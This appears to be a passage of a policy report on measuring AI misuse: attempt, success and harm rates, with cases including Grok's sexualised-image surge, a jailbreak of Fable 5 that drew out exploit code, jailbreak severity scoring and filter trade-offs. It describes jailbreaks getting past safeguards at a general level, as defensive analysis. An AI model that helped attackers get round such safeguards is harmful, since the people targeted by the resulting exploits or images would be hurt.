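Grok provides the clearest case of a sudden rise in use. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold increase. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. That is nearly six times the total number of images in the earlier period,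 so the number of sexualised images must have risen at least that much.

The number of images fell sharply after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing also dropped, from about half around the New Year to below 10 per cent by mid-January. But Grok's own app and website remained open, and people could make more explicit images there. Some of the apparent fall may therefore reflect users moving to places where the researchers couldn't count the images.

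These figures show that use can multiply within days when people learn that a model will do something they want. They don't measure attempts, because nobody counted the requests that Grok refused. The surge also followed free publicity for a feature that anyone could use in a single message, rather than a jailbreak. A published jailbreak for weapons work would interest far fewer people, and they would need much longer to do anything with it.

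Other evidence suggests a weaker response. In the older chat data that Creo and colleagues studied, attempts stayed level even as models gave fewer toxic replies. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier work in which disclosing software flaws prematurely didn't seem to increase the volume of attacks. The response probably depends on how many people already want what the method provides and how much work remains once they have the method. Grok's users wanted a picture and got it in one step, whereas most people who read about a software flaw have no use for it and would have to build an attack before they could exploit it.

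AI companies could settle much of this with records they already hold. Once a jailbreak is public, a company can search its stored conversations for the same method and count the accounts that used it each day, before and after publication. Uses before publication would show whether anyone had been keeping the method secret. The company could also check whether the later users had attacked the model before, which would separate newcomers from people who had switched methods.

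## Which rate each safety decision needs

Developers need an accurate rate only if its plausible values would lead them to different decisions. Otherwise, a bound is enough. For example, if a model's answers would be useless to attackers even if every attack succeeded, its developer can release it without knowing the success rate.

| Decision | What most often changes the answer | What a bound can replace | Likely mistake |
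|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withdraw a model | Harm rate | Success rate, by assuming that determined attackers get through | Withdrawing a model because one attack worked |
| Rank jailbreaks for repair | Harm rate and likely number of users of each jailbreak | Success rate, if attackers can retry | Repairing the most reliable jailbreak first, however useless its results |
| Set a filter's strictness | Success rate and false alarms at each setting | Attempt rate and damage | Counting only missed attacks |
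| Fix a risk threshold | Expected harm | Attempt rate and success rate, by assuming the worst | Limiting a percentage that falls when harmless traffic grows |
| Inform the public | Prevalence for ordinary failures, harm rate for misuse | Attempt rate | Publishing a percentage without its denominator |

### Releasing or withdrawing a model

A company deciding whether to release a model can start by assuming that determined attackers will get past the safeguards, since AISI has done so with every model it has tested. If the company could accept the resulting harm, it doesn't need a precise success rate. Otherwise, the decision depends on how much time and money an attack takes.

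In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. In its later post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit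 one of them.

The two sides agreed that a government should be able to stop a release, but disagreed about whether this evidence was enough to do so. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if models don't meet high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

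| | Known on 12 June | Known on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | No public figure | No public figure |
| Success rate | The method had worked at least once, and thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak | A new classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases, and there was still no known universal jailbreak |
| Harm rate | Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws | At least eight other models could write the same exploit code |
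| False alarms | Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad | The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests |

Anthropic relied mainly on the harm rate. An attacker who can get the same result from GPT-5.5 loses nothing if Fable 5 is withdrawn. Anthropic also objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic's statement on 12 June described only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic later called the behaviour routine defensive work and a borderline case for the safeguards, but its July post on safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The comparison with other models supports the claim that the code did little harm better than Anthropic's account does, because even Haiku 4.5, a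 much weaker model, could write the code.

A successful attack can reveal a dangerous weakness even if it causes no harm, so people who judge a model by whether attacks succeed would still worry about the next one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous for public release. If attackers can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, they have something close to Mythos 5.

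Whether it did so here depends on whether the Amazon method could also reach abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. A short suspension while testers tried to extend the method would have been reasonable on this view, but one reproducible example of routine work was poor grounds for a long suspension.

Someone focused on ordinary use would have objected to the suspension from the start, because it did nothing about common failures such as invented facts and sent users to other models that may fail more often. An expected-harm calculation would also have had to include the security work that defenders could not do during those nineteen days.

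Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained the new classifier and compared the Amazon results with those of other models. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, blocking one more method can't have changed the total risk much.

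The attempt rate apparently played no part in the decision. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched that data for earlier uses of the method. Evidence that criminals were already using the method would have strengthened the government's case, though finding no earlier uses would not have proved that the method was safe.

### The pause of November 2026

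Anthropic later chose to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei disclosed the recent pause in an essay published on 30 November 2026, writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

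That sentence is the evidence Amodei gave for the pause. It includes no success rate, no false alarm rate and no definition of the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or could catch them only by blocking too many harmless requests. Either problem would be a reason to wait, but the two would need different fixes.

Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no safety or security incident triggered that delay. The delay is a separate step, so it should not count as further evidence about the classifiers.

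The reasoning behind the pause is sound even without figures. When a more capable model gives a forbidden answer, that answer is more likely to be usable, so a success rate that was acceptable for one model can be too high for the next.

People who count only real help to attackers would want proof that the new models provide more of it, because otherwise the old standard would be enough. Those who judge safeguards by successful attacks would accept the pause but want to know how long red teams took to break the safeguards. Anthropic could publish that time without describing the attacks.

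### Ranking jailbreaks for repair

A company that receives a hundred jailbreak reports has to choose which to fix first. It can usually assume that each jailbreak works, because the person who reported it has demonstrated it and attackers can retry. It mainly needs to know what each jailbreak gives an attacker and how many people are likely to use it.

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

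- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. If only some outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, the score falls.
- **Breadth** is the number of different tasks or targets for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
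- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessors add the four scores and convert the sum into a level. They can raise the level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it when there is no quick fix or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

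The special rule for capability gain makes mathematical sense. If each point on an axis stood for a constant multiple of the risk, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying risks, much as expected-harm models do. But a score of 0 would then leave the risk unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. Without the rule, a jailbreak that adds no capability could reach a high level by being broad, easy to use and public.

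Capability gain is a proxy for the harm rate, because both concern help beyond what the attacker could get elsewhere, but it is a judgement about a technique rather than a share of failures. Discoverability and ease of weaponization are proxies for the number of attempts, on the assumption that more people will use a jailbreak that is easy to find and apply. Ease of weaponization also partly reflects the success rate, because a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower than one that works on the first try. Breadth affects both how many attackers would want the technique and how much damage they could do with it.

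#### Why Log4Shell can score zero

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, so the capability gain is high. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

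This result is right for deciding what to fix first, because engineers who spend a week blocking the rediscovery of Log4Shell can't spend that week on a jailbreak that finds unknown flaws. But the falling baseline, like any comparison with competitors' models, can hide a rise in total danger.

A jailbreak's score can also rise if the jailbreak still works on the company's next, more capable model. A company that leaves CJS-0 jailbreaks unfixed should therefore retest them before each release.

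Anthropic has an interest in how the scale treats such cases. By its account of the evidence, the Amazon finding offered nothing that weaker models couldn't do, so it would probably have been rated CJS-0. Even repairing it would then not have been urgent, although the finding took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic's interest is a good reason for someone other than the model's developer to score capability gain, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

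#### The missing count of real use

None of the four axes measures how often people use a jailbreak. For example, two jailbreaks can have the same capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization even if one is on a public website, where few people have shown interest in it, and the other circulates in a closed criminal group.

| | Public website | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 40 | 2,000 |
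| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Usable results per day | 0.02 | 1 |

The public jailbreak scores higher on discoverability, but the closed group's produces 50 times as many usable results. Anyone ranking jailbreaks by expected harm would fix the closed group's first.

Assessors have good reason not to lower a jailbreak's score just because no one has been seen using it. A researcher may report a jailbreak before any attacker has found it, and a company that waited for attacks would be waiting for harm to occur. Companies' records also show that they miss attacks. But this doesn't justify ignoring use that the company can see, which assessors can already include through their discretion to raise scores. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic does mention active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class, which calls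 for immediate action.

Security specialists might object more strongly to stopping at zero capability gain, because a minor jailbreak can become one step in a serious attack. The rule on combined jailbreaks deals with this only if it also covers jailbreaks that scored zero. By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating system, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

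### Setting how strict a filter is

A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. Developers can measure both effects by running known attacks and harmless requests through the filter at each setting. They know much less about how many real attacks the filter will receive and how much harm each would cause, but they can often choose a setting without that information.

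Take the invented chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Suppose a stricter setting reduced the success rate from 5 to 3 per cent but blocked another 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, or about 100,000 a day. If each wrongly blocked conversation costs its user $1 in lost time or value, the stricter setting costs $100,000 a day. It is worthwhile if

damage per usable result > $100,000 ÷ usable results prevented per day

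With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the answer depends on the attempt rate as follows:

| Attempt rate | Extra attacks stopped per day | Usable results prevented per day | Damage at which the stricter setting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.02 | $5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.2 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | $50,000 |

Suppose a usable result in biology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from each usable result is then $10 million, so the stricter setting is worthwhile at all three attempt rates. For a scam that does $20,000 of damage, the stricter setting isn't worthwhile at any of them. The company needs a better estimate of the attempt rate only for cases in between, such as a cyberattack that would do $1 million of damage.

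Counting only missed attacks would always favour the stricter setting, up to the point where the filter blocked everything. The stricter setting would look terrible if judged by ordinary use, because it wrongly blocks 500 harmless conversations for every extra attack it stops. That ratio fairly describes what users experience, but it doesn't account for how the harm from a missed attack compares with the harm from a wrongly blocked conversation.

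False alarms also affect some users more than others. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so many users still get an answer. Security engineers lose more, because finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work".

Some of the lost work would have prevented attacks. Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos models, has verified at least 129,000 software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many flaws blocked users would have found, since those organisations had special access and many other defenders can use other tools. But it shows that false alarms can leave software unrepaired as well as annoy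 customers.

Anthropic uses different settings for different people. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. If vetting makes attacks a hundred times rarer within this group, the strict filter would block a hundred times as many harmless conversations for each attack it stopped, so a looser setting makes sense. The security objection is that attackers will try to steal or rent these accounts, which would raise the attempt rate where the filter is weakest.

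People who care only about real help to attackers would want the filter to block a request only if the answer would give an attacker something new. Anthropic tries to do this for software flaws by letting Fable 5 find flaws that other models can find and blocking it from finding harder ones. This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before finding it. The safety margin covers some of that uncertainty, but it also blocks some requests from people with ordinary bugs.

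A company can also monitor more conversations than it blocks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude rates the safety of each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, the method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Using it as a filter would block a million harmless conversations a day on the invented chatbot, but using it to choose conversations for further checks inconveniences nobody. Since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so anyone who set a filter based on the attacks known before then would have underestimated how many there were.

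### Fixing a legal or company threshold

A law or company policy on catastrophic risk is ultimately about expected harm or the chance of a very large loss. Estimates of either can differ tenfold or more, so rule-makers usually need something an inspector can check.

One option is to classify models by what they could do if misused. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, an idea borrowed from nuclear facilities and laboratory biosafety levels. Regulators would not need to know the attempt rate, because they would assume that somebody will try to misuse the model. Amodei similarly wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of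 its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Those who favor measuring expected harm would object that such levels treat a model with a thousand vetted users the same as one with a billion anonymous users. The simplest correction is to vary the required safeguards by type of access, which a regulator can verify much more easily than the number of attackers.

A rule could also require particular defences. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use in production. An inspector can check whether a company has installed them, but a company could install them all and still be easy to attack, so the rule also needs a test of how well the company's safeguards resist attack.

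A limit on the success rate works only if the rule also fixes the attacker's skill, budget, access and number of tries. Otherwise, a company could meet a 1 per cent limit by testing with thousands of weak attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed a goal of building an automated red team at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Automated attackers could make tests repeatable. Regulators would need to run one themselves, or have an independent body do so, because a company in control of the attacker could weaken it to get a lower rate.

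A limit on prevalence would work less well for rare dangers, because a company could meet it just by attracting more harmless users. It suits common failures, such as encouraging self-harm, where each affected conversation matters and there are enough cases to measure.

Any threshold also has to cover every route to the model. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its bioweapon classifiers. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to attack a model, but even one attempt per million exchanges would have meant 133 attempts without those classifiers, and a low success rate on the public product would not have applied to them.

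Companies sometimes state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", which concerns a model's own misbehaviour rather than attacks by users. Readers can examine the argument for such a claim, but those who accept every step could still disagree about whether the risk is low enough.

If governments can block models, Amodei wants them to follow a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports giving governments this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature. The Fable 5 case supports Lifland's point. Both sides could have agreed on every fact about the Amazon report and still disagreed about whether one narrow jailbreak justified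 a suspension. A published threshold would at least have made clear beforehand which facts mattered.

### Telling the public how safe a model is

Members of the public want to know different things. A parent may want to know how often a chatbot gives harmful advice to someone who isn't attacking it, which is a question of prevalence. Someone worried about terrorism needs to know whether attackers can get useful help, and how hard it is to get. Neither usually needs the attempt rate, and companies that don't know it can give a range.

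Public scores mostly measure resistance to attack. Gray Swan labels its scores for weapons requests as the chance of a break within one attempt, and gives Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent for biological weapons. This label makes the denominator clear, which many published rates fail to do.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't look safe merely by refusing everything. But the index combines five tests, and the overall score alone doesn't show whether a model lost points by helping attackers or by turning away ordinary users. A hospital choosing a model for its staff might care most about how often it refuses harmless requests, which might hardly matter to a government official.

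People who judge a safeguard failure by how much it really helps an attacker would object that none of these scores measures that. Uplift trials could, but they are too slow to run for every release. A company can instead bound the attacker's gain by reporting whether older or freely available models give equally good answers, as Anthropic did for the Amazon findings. It should name the models and publish the comparison, because readers cannot otherwise check a claim of "no unique capabilities".

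Publishing the price of an attack, unlike publishing prevalence, lets attackers use a ranking such as FAR.AI's to find the weakest model. But skilled attackers can identify that model themselves, while most customers can't. Delaying publication briefly so the developer can make repairs would protect users better than keeping the price secret.
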